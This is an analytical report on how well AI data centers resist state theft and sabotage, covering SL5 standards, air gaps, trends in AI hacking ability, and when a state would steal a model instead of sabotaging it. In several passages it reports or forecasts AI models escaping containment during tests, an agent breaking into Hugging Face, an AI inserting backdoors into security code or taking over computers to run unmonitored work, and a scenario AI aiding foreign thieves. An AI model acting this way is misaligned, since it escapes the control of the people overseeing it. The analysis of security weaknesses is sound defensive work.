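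Developers have so far concentrated their chips in huge clusters because chips that work closely together need fast connections, and because it is easier to arrange power and permits for a few big sites. According to the compute-denial model's projections, a few dozen sites will continue to hold most of each country's AI compute. Google DeepMind's experiments with loosely connected groups of chips suggest that training could spread out without losing much quality, but so far only for small models.

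A very large campus also has some of the advantages of dispersal, because an attack that destroys one hall may leave the others working if they don't all depend on the same substation or cooling plant. A developer can get more of those advantages by training at one or two well-guarded sites, storing encrypted checkpoints elsewhere, and planning how to take over other chips in an emergency. The encryption keys would need as much protection as the weights, but they are far smaller and easier to guard than another data center.

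## How well protected are AI data centers against states?

AI data centers are probably not secure against a determined attack by a leading cyber power. The top American developers may be able to stop most criminals from stealing their models, but protections against the most capable states are still mostly at the planning stage. Even a site that carried out those plans in full would be better protected against theft than against sabotage.

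### Where American developers stand

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that in mid-2025 no company had reached SL3, the level on RAND's scale meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 for the security of their model weights at the end of 2024, partly because he assumed that about 1,000 employees at these companies could work with the weights. He thought Google might be at SL3. IAPS, drawing on 21 experts, concluded that AI data centers were "not on track" to withstand advanced states.

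The developers' own statements are no more reassuring. Anthropic said the security measures it added in May 2025 were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after an agent running on its models broke into Hugging Face, the company isolated risky workloads, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and cut back standing access rights. OpenAI was worried about its own models getting out, but a foreign hacker who got in could have used some of the same weaknesses.

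The public record may also be incomplete. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it believed the attacker was acting alone. IAPS found that most AI companies had no duty to report such incidents.

Outsiders can't easily check a company's security level without an agreed standard, and IAPS found none written for AI data centers. The American government has started work on one. In July 2026 its standards agency, NIST, published a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). A law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes the draft as an analysis of threats and security gaps with some basic recommendations. A NIST workshop agenda (2026) also lists a RAND talk on an SL3 standard, so experts are still working out how to define and check a level two steps below SL5.

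Companies may not go much further by themselves. IAPS points out that some of the harm from a breach falls on national security and on competitors. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways of raising security, from self-regulation to compulsory government standards. They rated self-regulation lowest for security and thought compulsory standards had the best chance of stopping states but would cost industry the most. Government involvement doesn't guarantee security, though, because foreign hackers frequently breach high-security government systems too.

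### What is known about Chinese sites

There is much less evidence about Chinese sites. Dean puts the leading Chinese developer's protection of its weights at level 0 at the end of 2024 and level 1 a year later, but he bases these ratings on incentives, not inspection. A company like DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, has little reason to guard them but still wants its training runs to work, so a low rating for protection against theft is weak evidence of how well it could resist sabotage.

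The ByteDance intern's case is better evidence, because the tampering actually happened. In 2024 ByteDance, a leading Chinese developer, had weak protection against insiders on some of its research machines. It may have fixed the problem since, and the case can't show how well China would protect a government site.

In AI 2027, DeepCent overtakes OpenBrain in weight security by April 2027. Dean attributes this to the Chinese government getting involved earlier, fearing American cyberattacks more, and having one main site to protect. These are sensible reasons to expect a national project to be secure, but we can't infer from them how secure Chinese companies' current sites are.

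### What hardening consists of

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed draft of what SL5 would require, published by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI developers. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and better chips. It is meant for a company close to automating AI research, which is roughly OpenBrain's position in early 2027.

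The company isolates its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to outside networks. Smaller "weight enclaves" inside that network hold the most valuable models. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only code that the company has tested and digitally signed. Experiments designed by an AI run outside the enclave with limited permissions.

**Limits on outgoing data.** Hardware caps the speed at which data can leave an enclave. Dean expects the best model of December 2027 to take up five terabytes. If the cap were one megabyte per second, a thief using the whole connection would need

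5,000,000 megabytes / 1 megabyte per second = 5,000,000 seconds

or about 58 days. One megabyte is roughly 170,000 words of plain text, so researchers could still get a lot of results out. The cap works even if nobody notices the theft, as long as the model is much bigger than the output the company needs. It is useless for protecting a one-kilobyte research secret, which would get through in a thousandth of a second.

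**Vetted and compartmentalized staff.** The draft sorts staff into five levels of trust. Only top-level staff may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal research secrets, and the experts they consulted thought human spying was highly feasible for attackers at every level. Their main remedy is compartmentalization, giving each person access to only part of the work.

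Vetting and smaller teams reduce the risk from spies but don't remove it. In the January 2025 poll that Dean used for his sabotage estimates, participants gave a 51 percent chance that an American government project with 200 top researchers would contain at least one spy or coerced person, even if the government tried to avoid this. For a Chinese project, they gave 32 percent. If every researcher is equally likely to be compromised, independently of the others, the American estimate works out to a risk of about 0.36 percent per person, and a team of 100 would still have a 30 percent chance of including at least one compromised researcher.

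**Trusted hardware.** An SL5 chip could prove which software it is running and keep its memory secret even from the computer it is installed in. Current chips fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of this protection, and makers of commercial AI chips don't claim to protect them against physical attack. Designing a better chip takes years, so AI developers would have to involve chip makers early. Developers would also have to inspect deliveries, because someone who alters a chip at the factory could get around every other protection.

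**Physical protection.** The secure areas have no windows unless safety rules require them, and people enter through double doors that stop others from following them in. Shielding blocks radio signals because equipment can leak encryption keys through its radio emissions or power use. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such eavesdropping.

### Stopping theft and stopping sabotage

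Thiergart and colleagues want to keep models unaltered and available as well as secret, which goes beyond the scope of RAND's 2024 report. But several of their measures protect much better against theft than against sabotage.

| Measure | Against theft | Against sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Blocks remote theft | Blocks remote tampering, but not attacks through people, deliveries or the power supply |
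| Limit on outgoing data | Strong for weights, almost useless for secrets | None |
| Tested and signed code | Makes it harder to run a program that copies weights | Strong, if the reviewers spot the harmful change |
| Two-person rule and vetting | Strong against a lone spy | Strong against a lone saboteur |
| Radio shielding | Blocks some eavesdropping | Very little |
| Offline checkpoints | Slightly harmful, since there is another copy to steal | Strong against deletion and crashes |
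| Spare transformers | None | Strong against a long power failure |

A limit on outgoing data does not prevent tampering, because a harmful change is incoming data and can be tiny. Code review and the two-person rule are more useful. ByteDance's intern would have found tampering much harder if a second person had needed to approve everything he ran.

The draft's physical requirements mainly cover access to the site and signals leaking from it. They don't cover backup power, so a developer would have to take those requirements from other standards. A site could meet all of the draft's physical requirements and still lose months if someone destroyed its transformers.

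Protecting against theft can make sabotage easier, because a saboteur only has to disable one building if the enclave is confined to it.

### What gets across an air gap

AI 2027 says that America's cyberattacks of early 2027 do no serious, immediate damage because their targets are isolated. This is plausible for attacks over the internet. Without a connection, hackers can't explore the network, send instructions to software they have already planted, or see whether it worked. Sandworm's hackers spent months inside the networks of Ukraine's power companies before the 2015 blackout, and an air gap would have made that extremely difficult.

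But a working AI site can't be completely sealed, as Stuxnet showed at Natanz. These things still have to get in:

- **Data and software.** Models need new training data, and computers need updates. Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data in a separate area until it had passed automatic screening, with people reviewing whatever looked suspicious. They acknowledge that the best screening available is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.
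- **Hardware.** A growing site receives new chips, cables and cooling equipment all the time, and IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with any of these before installation.
- **People.** Staff, repair workers and builders all have to enter, and any of them could be working for another government.
- **Electricity and often water.** An attacker can cut these off without getting anything past the air gap.

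Cables between sites are another weak point. The draft allows an isolated network to cover several sites if the traffic between them is encrypted twice, with equipment from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even this would keep out a state.

An air gap is also weakest while a site is being built. In Dean's scenario, China moves its researchers into the isolated zone in early 2027, just as the United States retaliates. That would be a good time to get an agent or a doctored part inside.

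In Dean's forecast, an air gap limits the damage from sabotage but doesn't prevent it. Between December 2026 and December 2027, DeepCent's security level for weights rises from 3 to 5, the highest level, while the share of research speed it loses to sabotage rises from 2 to 40 percent. Both can rise because the security level measures protection against theft and the American AIs are improving quickly. Dean thinks China's project would do far worse without its isolation.

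### What isolation costs

Isolation could make it very hard to train one model at several distant sites. With a cap of one megabyte per second, sending one copy of a five-terabyte model between enclaves would take about two months. Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff carry large transfers on encrypted disks instead, and they suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its fast links to avoid such delays.

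The rules on code would slow researchers down too. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and every change would need to be tested and signed before it ran. On average, ByteDance's engineers stopped training jobs more than 100 times a day to change code or data. Many of those jobs could presumably run outside an enclave, but work on the best models could not.

Monitoring is also expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary security monitoring may not be able to keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster. It adds that the value of lost computing time makes it harder to decide whether to shut down a cluster after a suspected break-in. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the model use it covers.

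OpenAI has since shown that a leading developer can train frontier models without live internet access, which is a partial test of how workable isolation is. In October 2026, after a series of incidents, it barred its frontier models from the internet during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models now use a stored copy of the web (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems.

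In August, OpenAI had already reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures. It had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Some of this delay was for monitoring and alignment work, so the delay from isolation alone can't be determined.

OpenAI's arrangement is also less strict than an SL5 air gap. OpenAI wanted to keep its models off the internet, while an SL5 network would cut off the staff and computers around them too. The arrangement still offers some protection against sabotage. Its stored copy of the web doesn't change, so engineers can screen it once, though they could miss poisoned pages.

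### When could SL5 arrive?

Dean's forecast has both sides reaching SL5 for weights by December 2027.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain, weights | DeepCent, weights | OpenBrain, secrets | DeepCent, secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

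The forecast is less consistent about secrets. Its data table gives OpenBrain level 5 in December 2027, but the text says OpenBrain would reach it in 2028, after another three to six months of work. The forecast also requires OpenBrain to cut the number of people with access to its most valuable secrets from 2,000 to 100 in a year, with no spies left among them. Given the poll's estimate of the risk per person, a team of 100 would more likely than not be free of spies, but Dean's assumption that none would remain could easily be wrong.

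In a poll of security specialists at a FAR.Labs workshop in November 2024, 56 percent of the 27 people who answered disagreed that a government could bring an entire frontier AI project to SL5 in under six months, even if it made AI security its top defense priority and had a budget of more than $100 billion. Another 22 percent agreed, and the rest were neutral. In the same poll, 63 percent agreed that no company would achieve SL5 for its weights unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped.

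In the smaller January 2025 poll, ten participants gave a 41.5 percent chance that a cluster the size of Stargate, OpenAI's giant data center project, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean adjusted the figure upward because AI progresses faster and the government is more involved in his scenario. That makes sense within the story, but the unadjusted estimate from his own poll was below even.

Events since then make that date look less likely. Dean's forecast puts OpenBrain at SL3 for weights in December 2026, which may be about right for the best-protected American companies, though nobody has publicly shown it. Reaching SL5 twelve months later would require buildings and chips that take years to prepare. The head of the task force said it wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*). The March 2026 draft gives the target as 2028 or 2029.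 *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's original report, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

AI progress has also been slower than in AI 2027. At the pace Kokotajlo estimated in early 2026, the scenario's December 2027 events would happen in about spring 2029, within the task force's target. But the task force aims only to make it possible for a developer that has made the long-term preparations to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. If AI research sped up as suddenly as it does in the scenario, a developer that waited for clear signs of danger could spend the most important six months getting its defenses ready.

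## Does AI hacking help the attacker or the defender?

AI currently seems to help attackers more than defenders, at least on ordinary networks. That should change as software makers use AI to remove flaws before they release their code, but an AI race could be over by then. The developer of an isolated training cluster may benefit sooner, because it controls most of the software that runs there.

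### What AI 2027 assumes

In AI 2027, attack and defense improve together. Dean expects each side's AIs to keep patching flaws and inventing new defenses as the attacks get more advanced. He tentatively expects both projects to approach a "defense favoured limit" through 2028. Until then, the side with much better AI can do real damage, which is how American attacks slow DeepCent by 40 percent in December 2027 despite its air gap.

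Defense could eventually have the advantage between equally matched sides, even if a country with a big enough lead does a lot of harm first.

### The case for defense

The best-known argument for defense comes from Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was discussing whether a superintelligent AI could hack its way through every country's defenses, but the argument also applies to training clusters. It goes roughly like this:

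1. Carefully written software has fewer bugs per thousand lines than it used to, and this trend will probably continue.
2. Sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't affect the rest of the computer, reduces the amount of code that has to be free of flaws.
3. If developers have AI that is very good at finding bugs or proving code correct, they can remove the bugs before they release the software.
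4. The remaining bugs will mostly be in programs where security matters little, or will come from the difficulty of specifying what people want. Neither exception covers an attacker taking control of a critical system.
5. Defenders of critical systems will therefore have a large advantage in the end, and progress as fast as AI 2027's would get them there.

The evidence for the first premise is weak, since Buterin's trend line comes from a survey that an AI research tool compiled. The fourth premise may be too optimistic, because a company can prove that its software follows the access rules and still have given someone too much access. ByteDance's intern already had access to the company's machines, so flawless software wouldn't necessarily have stopped him.

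The third premise matters most for sabotage because it requires defenders to have good AI too. Buterin accepts that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many bugs at first, and he thinks defense is unrealistic when one side is very far ahead. His argument therefore supports Dean's long-run limit and is consistent with the 40 percent slowdown.

### The case for offense

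*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can let an unreliable AI fail hundreds of times, but a defender that gives an AI the same freedom could break the systems it is trying to protect. The defender also has to pay for AI to check everything, while the attacker may need only one flaw.

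*How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, points out that many systems can't be patched and that owners of many others don't install the patches. It also says that finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it. If this is right, attackers will have the advantage until defenders catch up.

The same post predicts that defenders will eventually have the advantage, because AI will also write more secure software. Schneier and Buterin therefore mostly agree on the outcome, but how long it will take is an open question, and the answer will differ between systems. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) gives standard cloud applications as an example of software that owners can patch quickly once someone finds a flaw.

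Kokotajlo (2025) is more pessimistic. Replying to Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he said that offense generally beats defense with AI, and he feared that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. The better AI might find an attack that nobody had prepared for, or undermine the defenses before anyone needed them. But he was talking about an intelligence explosion, when AIs six months apart could be very different, and a six-month gap matters much less at the current pace of progress.

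### How well AI can hack

The strongest recent result comes from a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or AIs practice attacks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest range in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computation.

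Zero Energy had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping hackers, so the result is a poor guide to what a criminal could do with the public version. But a government with its own model could switch off the safeguards too.

AI hacking still improved a lot during 2026. In April the institute reported the first AI to complete an older range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in.

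Researchers also measure progress by the length of the hacking tasks an AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. A separate study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

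These rates make it possible to convert a hacking advantage into a lead in time:

lead = doubling time × log₂(advantage)

At the measured rates, a six-month lead gives a country's AI a hacking horizon a little more than twice as long as its rival's. Respondents to Dean's poll thought a side would need a 23-fold advantage to gain a month in three, which would take a lead of 21 to 26 months at those rates. In AI 2027, the United States gets a 50-fold advantage when DeepCent is only about three months behind, because AI is improving so fast by then. If the poll is roughly right, sabotage by AI hackers becomes powerful only if AI research has sped up enormously or one country has fallen about two years behind.

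### The forecast for December 2026

In Dean's forecast for December 2026, OpenBrain's best AI has a hacking horizon of five hours and DeepCent's has one of two hours. That ratio fits the measured pace of progress, since DeepCent is about six months behind at that point in the story. The five-hour figure is harder to assess because the published measurements use different methods.

| Measurement | Success rate | Human comparison | Limit on the AI | Result |
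|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast, December 2026 | 50% | A top five-person team | Can't cost more than the team | 5 hours |
| Lyptus Research, models from early 2026 | 50% | Security experts | 2 million tokens | About 3 hours |
| AI Security Institute, models from spring 2026 | 80% | A cyber expert | 2.5 million tokens | Too high to measure reliably, with a longest task of 12 hours |

(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

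If the models in the Lyptus study date from February 2026 and progress continued at the rate it found, the best AI would reach tasks that take experts about ten hours by December. Dean's forecast of five hours is for a team of five, or 25 hours of work in total. If the Lyptus experts worked alone, the trend puts AI at less than half the forecast level.

The newest models may well be above that trend, but the institute's tasks are too short to confirm it. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. But these tasks are self-contained, like the competition problems whose times Dean divides by five. With the same discount, the institute's 12-hour task counts as at most 2.4 hours, or about half an hour if five people would finish it five times as fast as one person. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that an AI had reached Dean's five hours.

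However, the tests limited how many tokens the AI could use. A couple of million tokens usually cost far less than a day of an expert's time, so an AI with the budget Dean allows could do better than it did in these tests. Five hours is a reasonable guess for the best models of late 2026, but the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is an early example of how a state might use such models. AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 targets, while people made the main decisions. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the hackers were using its service. A government that ran a model on its own computers would avoid this kind of detection.

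Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and is urging the US government to spend more on AI for cyber operations, so its report is weaker evidence than a victim's disclosure would be.

Ordinary attacks have increased too. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap, openly available models. The agency found that the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and it still considers established security practices effective. AI mostly gives organizations that neglect those practices less room for error.

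Defenders have also been fixing large numbers of software flaws. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation at that time, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

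Horne's remarks are compatible with the rise in attacks that his agency reported three weeks later, because those attackers were using old weaknesses. But patches can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't yet installed the patch. AI makes that comparison faster.

### What a state could do with hacking agents

Labor has been one of the main limits on destructive cyberattacks. Hackers have to tailor an attack to its target and then adjust it whenever the victim changes its software. A government with thousands of capable AI agents could prepare many attacks at once and keep each one up to date. That would help with covert tampering at an AI developer, whose code changes every day.

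Agents might also weaken one of the main benefits of an air gap, which is that hackers can't send instructions to malware on an isolated network. An agent could decide for itself what to do next. It would have to get inside, probably with the help of a person or a delivery that had been tampered with. It would also have to find enough computing power to run and use it without anyone noticing. A training cluster has plenty of chips, but its operators closely monitor their use.

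AI hacking agents are likely to improve a state's ability to cause outages and delete data more than its ability to destroy physical equipment like transformers. Many industrial sites have mechanical safety devices, such as pressure relief valves, that no software can override. Hackers may also need to experiment on real equipment, as Stuxnet's makers did with centrifuges.

A state would probably use its AI agents for spying first. Spying carries less risk of retaliation than sabotage and doesn't reveal the attacker's access as an outage would. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

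A government may also be reluctant to let agents run a whole operation. An unreliable agent could expose the attack or spread beyond the target, as NotPetya did without AI. Intelligence agencies might prefer to automate separate steps and keep people in charge of the rest. AI could handle three-hour tasks in February 2026. If that length keeps doubling every 4.7 to 5.7 months, it will reach a month of full-time work during 2028. Sandworm's first blackout took 19 months to prepare, although much of that work could be split among many agents.

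### Why a training cluster is different

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns ordinary networks. Their staff open emails from strangers, some of their software is years old, and many have more connections to the internet than their owners realize. A state that wants to slow a particular AI project has to get into that project, whereas a criminal can try thousands of organizations and rob the weakest.

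An isolated cluster has few ways in, and its developer decides what software runs on it. The developer can use its best AI to search that software for flaws before anyone else sees the code, and can patch them without waiting for millions of customers to install an update. Private code is also harder to attack because outsiders usually can't get a copy to analyze, as Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* explains. But spies could steal the code, and much AI software builds on public components that anyone can study.

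A developer in a race might not use these advantages well. When thousands of new chips arrive every week, engineers have little time to check each connection and password. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Since these companies failed to contain their own tests, they would probably also make mistakes when isolating an enormous cluster.

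AI-written code could help either side. A good model may make fewer security mistakes than a tired engineer, but it can also write more code than people can review. Dean raises the possibility that an untrustworthy AI could insert backdoors into security code that people ask it to write. Once AI is far better than people at cybersecurity, it may be writing most of that code. The forecast estimates that in December 2027, OpenBrain's best model would have an 80 percent chance of taking over enough of the company's computers to run unmonitored work if it tried. It gives DeepCent's best model a 50 percent chance.

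A misaligned AI might help a foreign government if that served its own goals, as Agent-4 helps the Chinese thieves in the AI Futures Project's later scenario.

The cluster's advantages also don't extend to its suppliers. Its electric utility, for example, may have old equipment and a small security staff, much like the organizations the NCSC is worried about. The AI developer can't rewrite the utility's software or force it to install patches. As clusters become harder to hack, attackers will have more reason to target their suppliers.

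## When would a state steal a rival's model rather than sabotage it?

A state that trails in AI but has plenty of chips would usually gain more by stealing the leader's model than by sabotaging it. Sabotage makes more sense for a state that is already ahead, or for one with too few chips to catch up even with a stolen model. A state could do both, but each operation can spoil the other, so the order matters.

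### What each one achieves

Mahmood (2026) writes in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, that a country can catch up in a technology race by innovating faster or by slowing its rival's innovation. The numbers in AI 2027 show how much more a follower can gain from the first option.

When China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, the model is tripling the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, a progress multiplier of 3. Dean puts DeepCent's multiplier at 1.5 in December 2026. If DeepCent could use Agent-2 as well as OpenBrain does, its multiplier would double to 3. To close the same gap by sabotage, China would have to halve OpenBrain's multiplier, but Dean expects Chinese attacks to cause a slowdown of at most 5 percent.

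The further a state is behind its rival, the more it can gain by stealing the rival's model. A follower six months behind gains at most about six months by stealing the leader's newest model, because it would have built something similar in that time anyway. Theft becomes less valuable as the follower catches up, and a leader can steal little more than a few good ideas. Sabotage can delay a rival however close the two states are, but it doesn't improve the saboteur's own models.

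The gap between rivals can be larger than it looks, because developers keep their best models to themselves for a while. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* identifies these internal models as the most damaging to lose. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that many participants at a 2025 roundtable thought stolen weights could help even a rival that seemed close. According to one paper prepared for that meeting, stealing a model costs orders of magnitude less than training it.

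Theft does not stop the victim's work, however, so it does little to help a government that fears what its rival is about to build. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time article by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes a scenario in which China is about to reach superintelligence first and the United States threatens cyberattacks on Chinese data centers to prevent it.

### Who would prefer which

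| State's position | What theft offers | What sabotage offers | Likely first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, with plenty of chips | Up to the whole gap | A delay for the leader | Theft |
| Behind and short of chips | A good model it can't fully exploit | A delay for the leader | Theft, then perhaps sabotage |
| Ahead | A few ideas | A longer lead | Sabotage, if it attacks at all |
| No advanced AI project | A model it couldn't have built | Little, unless it fears the leader's AI | Theft |

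In AI 2027, China steals an American model, while the United States, which is ahead, tries sabotage. A state also has less reason to steal what it can't use. Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but these are of little use to a country without a serious AGI project. Stolen weights would be more useful, because the country could run the model for hacking or military work without knowing how to build the next one.

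A state with enough chips to run a stolen model may still have too few to keep up with the rival that built it. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and another 25 percent for experiments. By August it has about twice DeepCent's compute. At that ratio, if DeepCent had stolen Agent-3, matching both activities would take 12 percent of its compute for the copies and 50 percent for the experiments, leaving 38 percent for training and everything else. OpenBrain would have 69 percent of a stock twice as large left over, or more than three and a half times as much compute.

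The scenario reaches a similar result. By August, a compute shortage is holding DeepCent to half OpenBrain's pace, even with Agent-2, and new American export restrictions are likely to widen the gap. China has also lost its last spy at OpenBrain, so it must now train its own models. Because theft no longer helps China keep up, hawks in Beijing call for action against Taiwan, the source of most American AI chips, to slow OpenBrain down.

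China may be nearer to this position than its good models suggest. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organizations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google.

A follower might also accept being behind. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, describes a Chinese plan of this kind in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten). China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production, and until then it uses smuggled chips and stolen technology to keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. A government following this plan has little reason to sabotage American training runs, because it benefits from copying American progress. That would change if it came to believe that AGI was close and that even a short lag could be decisive.

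### Stealing now or waiting

A government that expects only one chance to steal a model has to decide when to take that chance. In AI 2027, China faces this choice in mid-2026, when it can steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain improving its security first.

A rough calculation supports waiting to steal Agent-2 instead of stealing Agent-1. The scenario estimates that a stolen Agent-1 would raise China's research speed by nearly 50 percent. That would add at most 3.5 months of research between July 2026 and February 2027, by which time DeepCent's own models would be about as useful as the stolen one. Agent-2 could raise DeepCent's research multiplier from 1.5 to 3, which would add 1.5 months of research every month. That would make up for the wait in less than two and a half months and add nine months of research in six months.

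On these numbers, waiting is better if an attempt in February is more than about 39 percent (3.5 / 9) as likely to succeed as one in July. The calculation is somewhat biased toward waiting, because it assumes that DeepCent can use Agent-2 as well as OpenBrain can and ignores how early progress helps later research.

By the same reasoning, China might wait again for Agent-3, an even better model that arrives a month later. But a state needs time to use a stolen model, and each month it waits gives its rival another month to find its spies. In the scenario, Russia waits too long and gets nothing.

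### How one operation can spoil the other

Theft and sabotage often depend on the same access. An insider who can copy a model may also be able to alter it, and hackers need to understand the network for either purpose. If the victim discovers the insider or the hackers, the attacker loses both options.

A state that wants to both steal a rival's model and sabotage its training has good reason to steal first. After a theft, the developer is likely to limit how much data can leave its data centers, which makes a second theft much harder but doesn't prevent tampering. After sabotage, it is more likely to vet its staff, review its code and search its network for intruders, and these measures would also hinder a thief.

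Sabotage can also reduce what a state can steal. A government that poisons a rival's model and later copies it gets the poison too. If it slows the rival down instead, it has less progress to copy, which would hurt a state that depends on a steady supply of the leader's ideas.

How quickly a victim would strengthen its security is uncertain. Participants in the January 2025 poll gave a 46.9 percent chance that the American government would learn of a weight theft within a month. They gave a 32.8 percent chance that, if it found out China had stolen a very capable hacking model, it would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months. Multiplying the two gives about a 15 percent chance that a theft would be discovered within a month and prompt that response. Dean therefore allows 12 months for the improvement. Simpler measures could come much sooner. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has closed most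 of its fast outside connections by May, three months after the theft.

### Would China steal only once?

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 but no later model. One reader called this naive, given how many insiders China already has. The scenario's team replied that a second theft had been a toss-up when they wrote it. They decided against one partly because OpenBrain and the American government could quickly make another attempt harder and slower to prepare. They also thought that China, only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027, would gain too little to make another theft worthwhile.

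The argument about cost fits poorly with the rest of the story. In August, Chinese leaders discuss action against Taiwan because of a two-month gap, and such action would be far more dangerous than another theft. At OpenBrain's multiplier of 25, two months of work equals more than four years of unaided research. The argument about preparation time is stronger. If an operation took four months to prepare and carry out, China might end up with a model that OpenBrain had already replaced.

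A researcher who commented on AI 2027 before its release later concluded that China would probably have stolen more than one model. The researcher expected China to get at least the results of Agent-3's or Agent-4's later training, and probably the full weights too, but still thought a single theft was plausible. The scenario has only three main models before December 2027, when OpenBrain's security becomes very good, so a second theft would give China two of the three.

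The disagreement is largely about file size. Agent-3 takes up about ten terabytes, and copying it out under OpenBrain's new limits would take more than three months. If a thief could compress the most useful part to a tenth of that size, copying it would take only about nine days. The researcher had become less confident in such limits because developers were moving toward smaller models with more reinforcement learning and better compression seemed possible.

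Repeated theft seems more likely than the story suggests, especially if the victim takes a year to reach SL5. China steals twice in the AI Futures Project's later scenario, but it has Agent-4's help the second time.

### Cheaper ways to copy a rival

A state may not need the weights. Algorithmic secrets are much easier to steal, and Dean thinks a fairly amateur attempt on an American company, such as paying an office cleaner $5,000, might succeed. About 1,000 employees at a leading company could probably reproduce important secrets from memory. A state with good engineers can apply those secrets to its own models without moving a large file or revealing the theft.

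In at least one proven case of this kind, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of the company's AI trade secrets in 2022 and 2023. According to Mahmood, Ding boasted of experience with Google's large computing platform and proposed to copy and improve it for China. The trade secrets covered how to build and run AI clusters, which would help a country train its own models.

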